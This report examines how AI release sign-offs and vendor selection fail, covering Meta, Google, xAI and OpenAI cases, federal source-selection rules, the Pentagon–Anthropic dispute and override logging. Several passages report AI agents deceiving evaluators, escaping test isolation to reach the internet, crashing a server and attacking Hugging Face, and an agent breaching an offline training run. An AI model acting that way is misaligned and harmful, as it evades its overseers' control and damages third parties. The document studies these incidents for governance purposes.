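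### Zuckerberg and the companion chatbots

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents from a lawsuit by Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico. He alleges that Meta, driven by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable limits on sexual conversations between its AI chatbots and children.

The documents include messages from early 2024 in which safety staff objected to plans for romantic chatbot companions. According to notes of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. In another message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

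Meta replied that the attorney general had picked out documents to give a false impression. The company said the same records showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create under-18 companions for romantic purposes.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Zuckerberg may have accepted the staff's advice on explicit material and rejected it on parental controls. But the evidence for the rejection is indirect, because it comes from other people's notes and messages about what he wanted. An employee who hears that the chief executive has decided something can't easily tell whether he really did, how much of the advice he had seen, or whether a manager is using his name to end an argument. If Zuckerberg had signed a short decision with reasons, Meta and its staff could now more easily show what happened.

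### Many signatures on one document

In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say. The document, more than 200 pages long, allowed chatbots, among other things, to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said the examples Reuters had asked about were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them.

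No one is publicly known to have recommended against these passages. All the departments apparently agreed, so sign-off was neither bypassed nor overruled. It is unclear whether the signatories read and accepted the passages or never noticed them. They could have missed them in a long document, since a lawyer may read for legal risk and an engineer to check whether contractors can apply the rules.

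Suppose each of four signatories has a 25% chance of reading a bad passage closely and an 80% chance of objecting if they do. Each then has a 20% chance of stopping it, so the chance that all four let it through is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. One person who had to read every rule about children, and was just as likely to object after reading the passage, would let it through only 20% of the time. A company that wants several departments to sign should therefore record which pages each one has checked and what it checked them for.

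### Cases at Google and xAI

At Google, the dispute is over changes made to reviewers' advice before it reached the approver. In March 2023, two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the release of the chatbot Bard because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, *The New York Times* reported the following month. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, removed their recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks.

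If the sources are right, the executives who approved the launch may never have seen a refusal. They would then have followed the recommendation they received, and a search for overrides would find nothing. Gennai's reply raises a fair question about whether the reviewers' job was to list risks or to advise on the launch. Google should have settled that before the review began. Even so, a manager who disagrees with the reviewers can attach a note instead of changing their text.

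A case at xAI, Musk's AI company, involved a much smaller change. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, circumventing the company's review of such changes. It did not name the person, but promised new checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. A company can change a model's behaviour within minutes by editing its instructions, so a sign-off that covers only new models is easy to bypass.

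### Releases that waited

There is less public detail about reviews that delayed or prevented a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power.

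As an overseer, the committee can examine a release that both the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive support. It is not public whether the advisory group had recommended release in those two cases, or whether the committee stepped in because an executive had overridden the group's advice. The committee may have acted as an extra reviewer by spotting something the advisers had missed, or it may have protected the sign-off from capture by backing advisers whom an executive had overruled. Executives might have accepted the delays without pushback because they respect the committee, or because they had little to lose from those particular delays.

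The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. An overseer who can ask for more data has considerable power if the release really does wait for it. But Not For Private Gain notes that the committee's members are part-time, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to support its oversight. Part-time directors can ask for more data, but they will struggle to find out what the company has left out.

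Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed this in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its testing. It said it had since mitigated a serious problem in that version, and it released a later one, so it did not override Apollo's advice. But that advice doesn't show whether the final model was safe enough, and Anthropic judged that itself.

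OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, one of the clearest public examples of a company giving up a planned launch for safety reasons. The safety team had found deception, overreach and unsafe use of external tools, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify the two evaluations.

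The model had also improved in a way customers would want. Jain said it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and Mint describes a choice between making a model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. A product team and a safety team could easily disagree about whether the model had done well in the same test run.

It is still not public who recommended shelving the model and who made the final decision. Executives may have followed the safety team's advice, Jain may have blocked the launch alone, or the product team may have withdrawn the model after seeing the results. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group took part. Its framework focuses on severe harm, while Jain's stated objections were about whether the model kept to its task and reported honestly.

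The timing also makes the case hard to generalise from. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with security incidents and was under intense public scrutiny. A launch that went wrong in October would have been unusually damaging, so executives had a commercial reason to accept cautious advice. Their response to similar advice in a quieter year would be more informative.

### Decisions taken before any release

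Some of OpenAI's most consequential decisions in 2026 concerned model development rather than release. In August, the company paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. It is not public who recommended the pause or who approved the restart.

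The weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face also involved a recommendation and a decision. Not For Private Gain, drawing on details that OpenAI released, gives this sequence:

- In May, a team noticed agents from supposedly separate test environments exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant.
- On 27 June, staff who were responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
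- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- The agents later regained internet access and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI seems to have followed the responders' advice in June, and the advice was bad. The responders may have judged reasonably from what they could see, since the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. A rule that the approver must follow the recommender would not have helped, but a second group with its own evidence might have, especially if it had asked in July why the agents were able to crash the server.

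Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems, or whether the committee took part in the decision to resume. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but by then it will be too late to change the decisions the committee examines.

In a later incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical security alarms already applied to this run, somebody either missed the deadline or decided that the breach was not critical.

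### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Most of these cases became public because somebody sued, leaked a document or spoke to a journalist, or because users noticed something was wrong. People have little reason to do any of this when an override turns out well. Suppose a company overrides 20 refusals in three years, and five of the releases go badly. If outsiders hear about three of the bad ones and one of the good ones, they will think 75% of overrides go badly, when only 25% do.

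The bias can also work in a company's favour. A bypass that works well for the person responsible leaves no recommendation behind and may never become public. A company can also choose to publicise a launch it held back, though in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

OpenAI appears so often partly because its executives and former directors testified under oath in the Musk trial. The shortage of cases from Google, Anthropic and xAI does not show that their procedures work better. The cases in this section illustrate ways a sign-off can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

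### Warning signs from inside

People inside a company can often see a failure well before the public does. Each of these signs is a good reason to ask for the original documents, though none proves that a decision was wrong.

| Kind of failure | What staff may notice | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | A team calls a launch a trial, preview or minor update, and nobody can find a recommendation from before it began | The dated recommendation, or a written exemption from the person who granted it |
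| Override without a named decider | Managers say that "the CEO decided", but the CEO has signed nothing | A signed decision that states which advice the CEO rejected and why |
| Doubts that never become advice | Reviewers voice concerns in chats and meetings, while the file contains only good scores | A written recommendation from the reviewers, including concerns they can't measure |
| Altered advice | The final document is milder than the reviewers' draft, and they did not make the changes | The original draft, with the manager's objections in a separate note |
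| Rubber-stamping | Several departments sign quickly and without comments, and nobody can say who checked a particular page | The name of the person who checked each part, and the evidence they used |
| A poorly informed overseer | Directors learn of launches from the press, or hear the reviewers' findings only from the chief executive | The recommendation itself, and a private meeting with the recommender |
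| Squeezed review | The final model arrives days before launch, and the date stays fixed when the model changes | A new review period that starts when the reviewers receive the final version |
| Decisions outside the sign-off | A team restarts a test or training run after an incident, and nobody can name who approved it | A written explanation of the cause, and approval from someone outside the team |

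A new head of safety could start with the last ten launches, including trials and changes to a model's instructions, and compare the date of each recommendation with the date the first outside user got access. If a recommendation is missing or came after that access, the company needs to explain why sign-off was bypassed. For the remaining launches, the head of safety could then ask the reviewers privately whether the document on file is the one they wrote.

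## Choosing an AI vendor: evaluators and the selecting official

When an organisation buys an AI system, some of the people with the most to gain work outside it. A vendor's sales staff can offer the department that will use the system a free trial, lend it an engineer and invite its head to speak at a conference. By the time anyone compares products, the department often has a favourite. It may then write the requirements around that product's features, so that even honest evaluators will give that product the best score.

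A poor choice is also hard to undo. A company can withdraw its own model, but a buyer that has trained its staff on one product and stored its records in that product's format has to pay to switch. If switching would cost $500,000, the vendor can charge almost $500,000 more than a rival over the rest of the contract and the buyer would still lose money by switching. A free first year worth $300,000 may therefore be a bad bargain. Evaluators should compare costs over the whole period of expected use, including the cost of switching.

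In many public purchasing systems, a losing vendor can challenge the award, a safeguard that model releases lack. The vendor knows the market and wants the contract. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to challenge the release of a model. But the vendor acts in its own interest, so it won't complain that every product in the competition was unsafe.

### How a US agency selects a vendor

US federal agencies have the most developed procedure for splitting evaluation from choice, which they call source selection. Its rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's common rulebook for purchasing. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026), the approver is a "source selection authority", or selecting official. This is the contracting officer who runs the purchase unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. A competitive purchase goes roughly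 like this:

1. The selecting official sets up an evaluation team with technical, legal and contracting expertise, and approves the strategy before the agency invites proposals.
2. The invitation lists every factor that will affect the award and their relative importance. Quality must always be among them, and price nearly always.
3. The evaluators rate each proposal on those factors alone and record its strengths, weaknesses and risks.
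4. If the agency negotiates, it does so with the strongest bidders, who then send final revisions by a common deadline.
5. The selecting official compares the proposals on all the stated factors, chooses one and documents the reasons.

The official may use other people's reports, but the decision must represent her "independent judgment". She must explain any tradeoff she relied on, such as what the agency gets for a higher price, but doesn't have to quantify it. In the Army, AFARS's *5115.308 Source selection decision* also requires the decision to be a single document that sets out her reasoning and that the government can release to outside reviewers.

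For purchases above $100 million, the Defense Department splits the recommender's job in two. The selecting official cannot be the contracting officer, and an advisory council must give the official a written comparison of the proposals and recommend a winner, according to AcqNotes' *DoD Source Selection Procedures*. The evaluation board below the council rates each proposal separately, and compares them or recommends one only if the official asks. An evaluator can still rate a favourite generously, but must justify each rating against the stated factors, and other people compare the proposals.

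Agencies differ in how far they separate the department that will use a product from the decision to buy it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Subpart 2015.3*, a panel recommends and the contracting officer selects after reviewing its advice. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *873.116 Source selection decision* (2021) covers some purchases by the Department of Veterans Affairs, for which advisers recommend a winner only if the selecting official requests it. By contrast, the housing department's rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *2415.303 Responsibilities*, generally makes the assistant secretaries of the departments that need the product the selecting officials when a purchase involves tradeoffs between price and quality. Their departments will use the product, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. But the proposer then approves its own purchase,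 so the evaluators are the main protection against a department that has already chosen a vendor.

### Why the weights come first

Suppose a federal hospital wants an AI system that drafts letters for patients going home. Two vendors bid, and the evaluators score each out of 10 on safety, function and price. The totals depend on how much weight each factor carries.

| | Safety | Function | Price | Total at 40/40/20 | Total at 35/35/30 | Total at 25/45/30 |
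|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.75 | 6.45 |
| Vendor B | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.95 | 7.25 |

With weights of 40% for safety, 40% for function and 20% for price, A wins by 0.2 points. With weights of 25%, 45% and 30%, B wins by 0.8. Either set is defensible if the hospital adopts it before knowing the scores. After seeing the scores, anyone who prefers B can propose the second set as a better reflection of the hospital's priorities, without mentioning B.

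The federal rules prevent the most obvious version of this, but they don't require numerical weights. An agency may describe the relative importance of its factors in words, and it doesn't have to disclose its rating method. The hospital could announce that safety and function matter equally and that each matters more than price. Weights of 40/40/20 and 35/35/30 both fit that description, but A wins under the first set and B under the second. To rule out this sort of adjustment, a buyer should write down the exact weights before it opens the bids, even if it publishes only the verbal description.

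Even when the weights are fixed, evaluators can change the result by adjusting the scores. If they give A an 8 for safety instead of a 9, its total under the first set of weights falls to 6.6 and B wins. B also wins, by 7.0 to 6.8, if they convert prices to points on a steeper scale that gives A a 4 and B a 9. So the hospital should also decide in advance what earns a 9 for safety and how it will turn dollars into points.

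A weighted total also allows a low enough price to make up for poor safety. The hospital can prevent this by setting a minimum safety score. A minimum of 6 would eliminate B whatever the weights.

### Choosing against the evaluators

Say the hospital has set no minimum, has announced the first set of weights and has not promised the contract to the highest total. The evaluators recommend A, and the selecting official prefers B. She may choose B, but 6.8 is less than 7.0 and she has to explain why B is still the better value. Her decision might read:

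> The evaluators scored vendor A at 7.0 and vendor B at 6.8 and recommended A. I accept their scores but choose B. In their test, 2 of A's 500 letters and 10 of B's contained a serious error. At 20,000 letters a year, that is about 80 errors from A and 400 from B. As the invitation to bid stated, our doctors will read every letter before it goes out. In a trial with 100 planted errors, the doctors caught 95, so I expect 4 faulty letters a year to reach patients with A and 20 with B. B costs $130,000 less a year and saves our doctors about 1,000 hours of editing. I judge these benefits worth the 16 additional faulty letters each year.

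The last sentence is uncomfortable to read, and many people would disagree with it. But her superiors can now see what she accepted and argue with it. They might start by questioning the 95% figure, because doctors who know they are in a trial read more carefully than doctors at the end of a shift. If the real figure is 80%, then 16 faulty letters a year will reach patients with A and 80 with B, a difference of 64 rather than the 16 implied by the 95% figure. They might also ask whether the test result could be due to chance. If the two products were equally accurate, a gap at least this wide would appear about 4% of the time.

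The selecting official can't justify choosing B by recalculating the totals with weights of 25/45/30, because the invitation told vendors that safety and function counted equally. She also can't rely on B's excellent customer support if support was not a stated factor. Writing that "B offers the best overall value" would restate her conclusion without giving a reason. If the invitation had promised the contract to the vendor with the highest total, she could not choose B, though she could reject every proposal and start again.

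In the federal system, vendor A can challenge her decision by filing a bid protest, a formal complaint, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The GAO lets selecting officials disagree with their evaluators if the decision is reasonable, follows the announced factors and is adequately documented. Her decision would have a fair chance of surviving a protest because it accepts the scores and explains the tradeoff under the stated factors. A decision that changed the weights without saying so would probably fail, even if B was the better product.

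An official who simply follows her staff can defend the award more easily. PubKGroup's *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work* describes a protest over an information technology order at the Social Security Administration, for which only Peraton and Leidos had submitted proposals. The contracting officer was the selecting official but was little involved, and a contract specialist did most of the work on the award summary. The GAO accepted the decision as the contracting officer's own because the specialist had worked under the officer's direction and supervision. Public Contracting Institute's *Independent Judgement of the Source Selection Authority* concludes that a protester needs compelling evidence that someone else was "pulling the strings".

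That is a low bar for independent judgement, but the GAO can hardly measure how hard an official thought, and if it tried, every award would invite a protest. An official who disagrees with the evaluators has to make her own case, while one who agrees can adopt theirs. This gives her a legal reason to approve their recommendation without scrutiny, in addition to the economic reason that Aghion and Tirole identified. An organisation that wants a second judgement can't get it from a signature under the evaluators' text. It could ask her to write one paragraph, before she reads their recommendation, on which product she would choose from the ratings and why.

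### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a simplification of the whole FAR. The government first issued replacement text for each part, which agencies could adopt as a "deviation" from the official rules. The General Services Administration adopted the new Part 15, which covers source selection, from 3 November 2025 (Koses, 2025, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*). Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the replacement texts. The government published the formal version as a proposed rule on 18 September 2026, with comments due a month later and no date for a final rule. For now, the old Part 15 remains in the official code, but agencies that have adopted the deviation follow the new one.

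The new text of FAR Part 15 still separates evaluation from the selection decision. A table in Edwards's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* shows that each keeps its own section, as do the responsibilities of those involved, though the section numbers have changed. The invitation must also still state the evaluation factors and their relative importance, as the side-by-side text in Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk* shows. This requirement comes from statutes, so rewriting the regulation cannot repeal it.

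The bigger changes affect how contracting officers deal with vendors between the first bids and the decision. Under the old text, an officer who wanted to negotiate had to admit all of the most highly rated proposals to the next round, unless that made too many for an efficient competition. Under the new text, the officer admits those "best suited for further negotiation". The officer must negotiate with every responsible bidder in that group, but can then negotiate further with one of them without doing the same for the others.

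This makes it easier for an agency buying AI to use a second round to get a vendor to run a missing safety test or promise notice of model updates. But an officer who favours a vendor can also coach it through a weak proposal while its rivals wait. A written note of each exchange, available to the evaluators, would make such coaching easier to spot. Edwards criticises the new text for leaving unclear what kind of bargaining it refers to, and recalls an old rule of thumb that contracting officers should tell bidders what was wrong but not how to fix it.

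A change to the definition of "deficiency" could matter more for safety. Under the old rules, a combination of weaknesses could count as a deficiency if it made the risk of poor performance unacceptable. Under the new definition, a proposal has a deficiency only if it fails to meet a material term of the invitation, such as price, quantity, quality or delivery, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). An AI system with several moderate safety problems might then have weaknesses but no deficiency. An agency that won't accept a product below a certain level of safety should therefore make that level a requirement in the invitation.

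The new text also gives agencies another way to choose. Besides weighing tradeoffs or taking the cheapest acceptable product, an agency can now take the product with the highest technical rating at a fair and reasonable price. In the hospital's case, B wins under the cheapest-product method if both products are acceptable. A wins under the highest-rating method if safety and function count equally and its price is fair. Since the method can decide the result just as the weights can, the selecting official should choose it before the bids arrive and without advice from any vendor.

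A separate proposal would let some losing vendors compare the official's decision with the evaluators' findings and see where they differ. On 23 June 2026, the government proposed that a vendor whose protest gets an independent review inside the agency should receive a redacted copy of the selection decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). The vendor could also receive the final technical evaluation and add new grounds of protest based on what it finds, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

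No federal acquisition rule yet governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). If the evaluators and the selecting official both rely on summaries from the same model, their errors will not be independent. The problem is worse if one of the bidders made the model.

### When the decision comes from above

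Evaluators have little influence when a political leader or chief executive decides to exclude a vendor altogether. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the most prominent example in AI.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic and put at risk a Pentagon contract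 worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. It also said it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models reliable. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for stating its position publicly and that it had misused a national security law to bypass the normal process for cancelling contracts.

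The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one designation, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also pointed out that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it.

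On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the statute does not require bad intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is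 not the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

This second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks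 a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may choose another vendor, and Lin said so in her ruling. Evaluators can also properly consider a vendor's limits on use, which one buyer may see as a safety feature and another as a risk that the product will refuse an order. But when senior officials exclude a vendor themselves, evaluators don't get to compare vendors on this point. If the Pentagon had instead made unrestricted lawful use a stated requirement in a competition, every vendor could have accepted or declined it, and evaluators could have tested how often each model refused legitimate tasks.

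The case also shows that a written recommendation can fail to protect a decision. Lin cited an internal Pentagon memorandum that gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. If she read it correctly, the advice on file had little to do with whether Claude would work safely. She also found that the risk assessment contained a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. The appeals court rejected the company's complaint about the lack of notice, so the law on this is unsettled. But even without a legal duty to give notice, an organisation would make fewer mistakes if it told a vendor its concerns and read the reply before imposing a ban.

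### Federal AI rules and waivers

US agencies also have rules for AI systems they have already decided to buy. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The purchasing memorandum directs agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, for instance by keeping the ability to move their data elsewhere. The memorandum on use requires minimum precautions for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum on use does not cover AI in national security systems, so it would not have settled much of the Pentagon dispute.

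An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also track waivers centrally and report them to the Office of Management and Budget, so an agency head can count them without searching through individual contracts.

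Waiving a test can do more damage than overriding a bad result, because an official who overrides a result at least knows what it was, whereas nobody learns the result of a waived test. Having the chief AI officer grant waivers is also questionable, since the same memorandum gives that officer the job of promoting AI in the agency, though the officer probably understands the systems better than anyone else who could decide. A company that copies the arrangement could let its AI lead recommend waivers and have someone with no targets for AI adoption approve them.

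### Evidence to ask a vendor for

A buyer usually knows less about a model than anyone involved in releasing it. The buyer can't inspect how the model was trained, and most of the test results it sees come from the seller. The invitation to bid should therefore state which evidence vendors must supply, so that refusing to supply it lowers a vendor's score.

| Ask for | What it helps evaluators find out |
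|---|---|
| Safety results for the exact version on offer, with every failed and repeated run | Whether the vendor reran a test until the product passed |
| Who chose and paid any outside testers | Whether the testers depended on the vendor for work |
| Whether the vendor's own safety staff advised against release, and what happened next | Whether the vendor's sign-off works |
| Access to the product before the award, for tests on the buyer's own cases | Whether the product performs as well in the buyer's setting |
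| A list of past incidents, with the dates on which customers heard of them | How quickly the vendor would warn the buyer |
| Notice of changes to the model, and the right to stay on the old version for a time | Whether the tested product is the one staff will use next year |
| The format in which the buyer can export its data, and a limit on price rises | What it would cost to leave |

Some vendors will refuse the third item. Others may have a useful answer, since a seller can have its own sign-off for large customers. Anthropic, for example, requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts.

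The buyer's own test is the most valuable item in the table because the vendor can't prepare for it. The test also has to be large enough. The hospital needs to check about 300 letters and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 letter in 100 has one. A demonstration with 20 flawless letters is consistent with an error rate of almost 14%. The hospital should choose the letters itself, include difficult cases and keep all of them from the vendors until the test.

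Evaluators should also check which of a vendor's statements are binding. Edwards distinguishes the promises in a proposal from the accompanying information, and notes that much of what evaluators score is information. A model's safety report is information. If the vendor got its 9 for safety because of a low error rate, the contract should include that rate, a way to measure it and the buyer's right to end the contract if the product gets worse.

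### Dividing the work on an AI committee

Hospitals and companies often assign AI purchasing decisions to a committee. A committee that both investigates a product and votes on whether to buy it is recommender and approver at once, and the members who investigated usually determine the result. The organisation can separate the two roles by making the committee's vote a recommendation to a named executive, who makes the final decision.

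Suppose a hospital's radiology department wants a tool that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The department describes the problem, the number of scans and what a missed stroke would mean for a patient. It should not name a product at this stage or judge the bids. The committee then assigns each part of the evaluation to someone who signs for it. A doctor from another department tests the tool on the hospital's past scans, a security specialist examines the connection to patient records, and a lawyer reads the terms on data and liability. A radiologist still has to advise on whether the flags make clinical sense, and one from another hospital is a better choice than the person who asked for the tool.

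The committee combines these parts into one recommendation and attaches any disagreement. The chief medical officer decides, because a missed stroke is a medical harm and someone with medical responsibility should accept the risk. If radiology reports to the chief medical officer and radiology's budget depends on the tool, another executive should decide. Everyone involved declares any payments, shares or research funding from the vendors before seeing the bids, and anyone with a stake steps aside. This rule must apply before the final vote, because a consultant to vendor A can help it more by helping to choose the test cases than by voting.

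A company that buys writing assistants or meeting software can use a lighter version. The team that will use the tool proposes it, one person from security and one from legal advise, and a budget holder outside the team signs. For a tool that handles no sensitive data and makes no decisions about people, one independent reviewer may be enough. As with model releases, someone outside the team should decide which purchases qualify.

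The committee's work continues after the purchase, because vendors change their models. The stroke tool that the hospital tested in March may run on a different model in September, under the same name and contract. The committee should keep its test scans and run them again after every substantial update. If the results get worse, the executive who approved the tool decides whether to keep using it, and the radiology department can switch it off until then.

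## Recording overrides and deciding who sees the record

People remember an override differently once they know how it turned out. The approver remembers making a confident decision if the release went well, and getting vague advice if it went badly. An override log records the recommendation, the decision and the reasons before anyone knows the outcome.

### What to log

| Event | Example | What to keep |
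|---|---|---|
| Release against advice | The safety group recommends refusal and the chief operating officer releases the model | The advice, the decision and her signed reasons |
| Refusal against advice | The group recommends release and she refuses | The same, plus what would change her mind |
| Condition dropped or weakened | The group would allow a release without file access, and she releases the model with it | The condition as the group worded it, and whatever replaced it |
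| Bypass | A team starts a customer trial before the group has made a recommendation | The date the first user got access, who allowed it, and a late recommendation |
| Recommendation softened before the group formally made it | A draft recommends refusal, but the final version recommends release with monitoring | Every draft, who changed it and why, and any dissent |

Refusals are easy to leave out of the log because nobody complains about a product that never launched. But without them, people reviewing the log can spot an approver who is too bold but not one who is too cautious.

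If the approver drops a condition that the recommender attached, the change is easy to miss because the recommendation and the decision are both marked "approve". A condition can also lapse after launch, for example if the company agrees to 60 days of extra monitoring and stops after 20. Each condition therefore needs a named owner and an end date.

The people involved in a bypass have little reason to report it, so whoever keeps the log has to look for bypasses by checking the list of launches, trials and changes to a model's instructions against the list of recommendations.

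For the other kinds, the company shouldn't rely on anyone to declare an override. The recommender and the approver can each fill in a form with the same choices: release, release on listed conditions, get more evidence, or refuse. A clerk or a simple program then opens an entry whenever their choices differ.

### Advice that changes before it reaches the approver

Comparing the final recommendation with the decision won't reveal that someone softened the recommendation before the approver saw it. Suppose a reviewer writes on Tuesday that a model should not launch. On Wednesday, the head of the safety group meets the product team and changes the text to "launch with monitoring". The approver accepts this on Thursday, and anyone who later compares the advice with the decision will conclude that she followed it. The dispute over Google's chatbot Bard was about an alleged change of this kind.

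The company writes its recommendations in a system that saves every version with a timestamp and the editor's name, and nobody involved can erase those versions. A later reader can then see that the refusal disappeared on Wednesday afternoon and who removed it. Many such changes are proper, since the product team may have fixed the fault or shown that a test was broken. Anyone who weakens a recommendation should therefore add a line explaining what new evidence or safeguard justified the change. If the two versions were separated only by a meeting, with no new evidence or safeguard, the change belongs in the log.

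Drafts don't help when a reviewer never writes a refusal because they expect it to be unwelcome. To catch this, each reviewer can record a private verdict before the group meets or talks to the product team. Two lines are enough, one for the verdict and one for the main reason. If four of six reviewers privately favour refusal and the group recommends release two days later, the overseer can ask whether the discussion persuaded them or they gave in to pressure.

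Some reviewers will still disagree after hearing everything. They should be able to attach a signed paragraph of dissent that the approver and the overseer receive unedited. Signing a dissent takes some courage, so the absence of one doesn't prove that everyone agreed. Giving a private verdict takes less courage because every reviewer has to give one.

If the company saves drafts, reviewers may do their real thinking in conversation because they know an early guess will stay on file. The company can reduce this risk by starting to save at the first version a second person reads, and by letting only the overseer and an outside reviewer open old versions.

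### The British ministerial direction

The British government has recorded one kind of override for decades. The top civil servant in each department, the permanent secretary, is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. Ministers set policy, but the accounting officer must check significant proposals against four standards, which HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* defines roughly as follows:

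- Regularity: the spending is lawful, has the authority of Parliament and the Treasury, and fits the agreed budget.
- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations.
- Value for money: it is good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out properly and on time with the resources it has.

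If a proposal fails a standard, the officer first looks for a way to change the proposal so that it passes. If there isn't one and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written direction and name the standard that the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the officer carries it out "without further ado".

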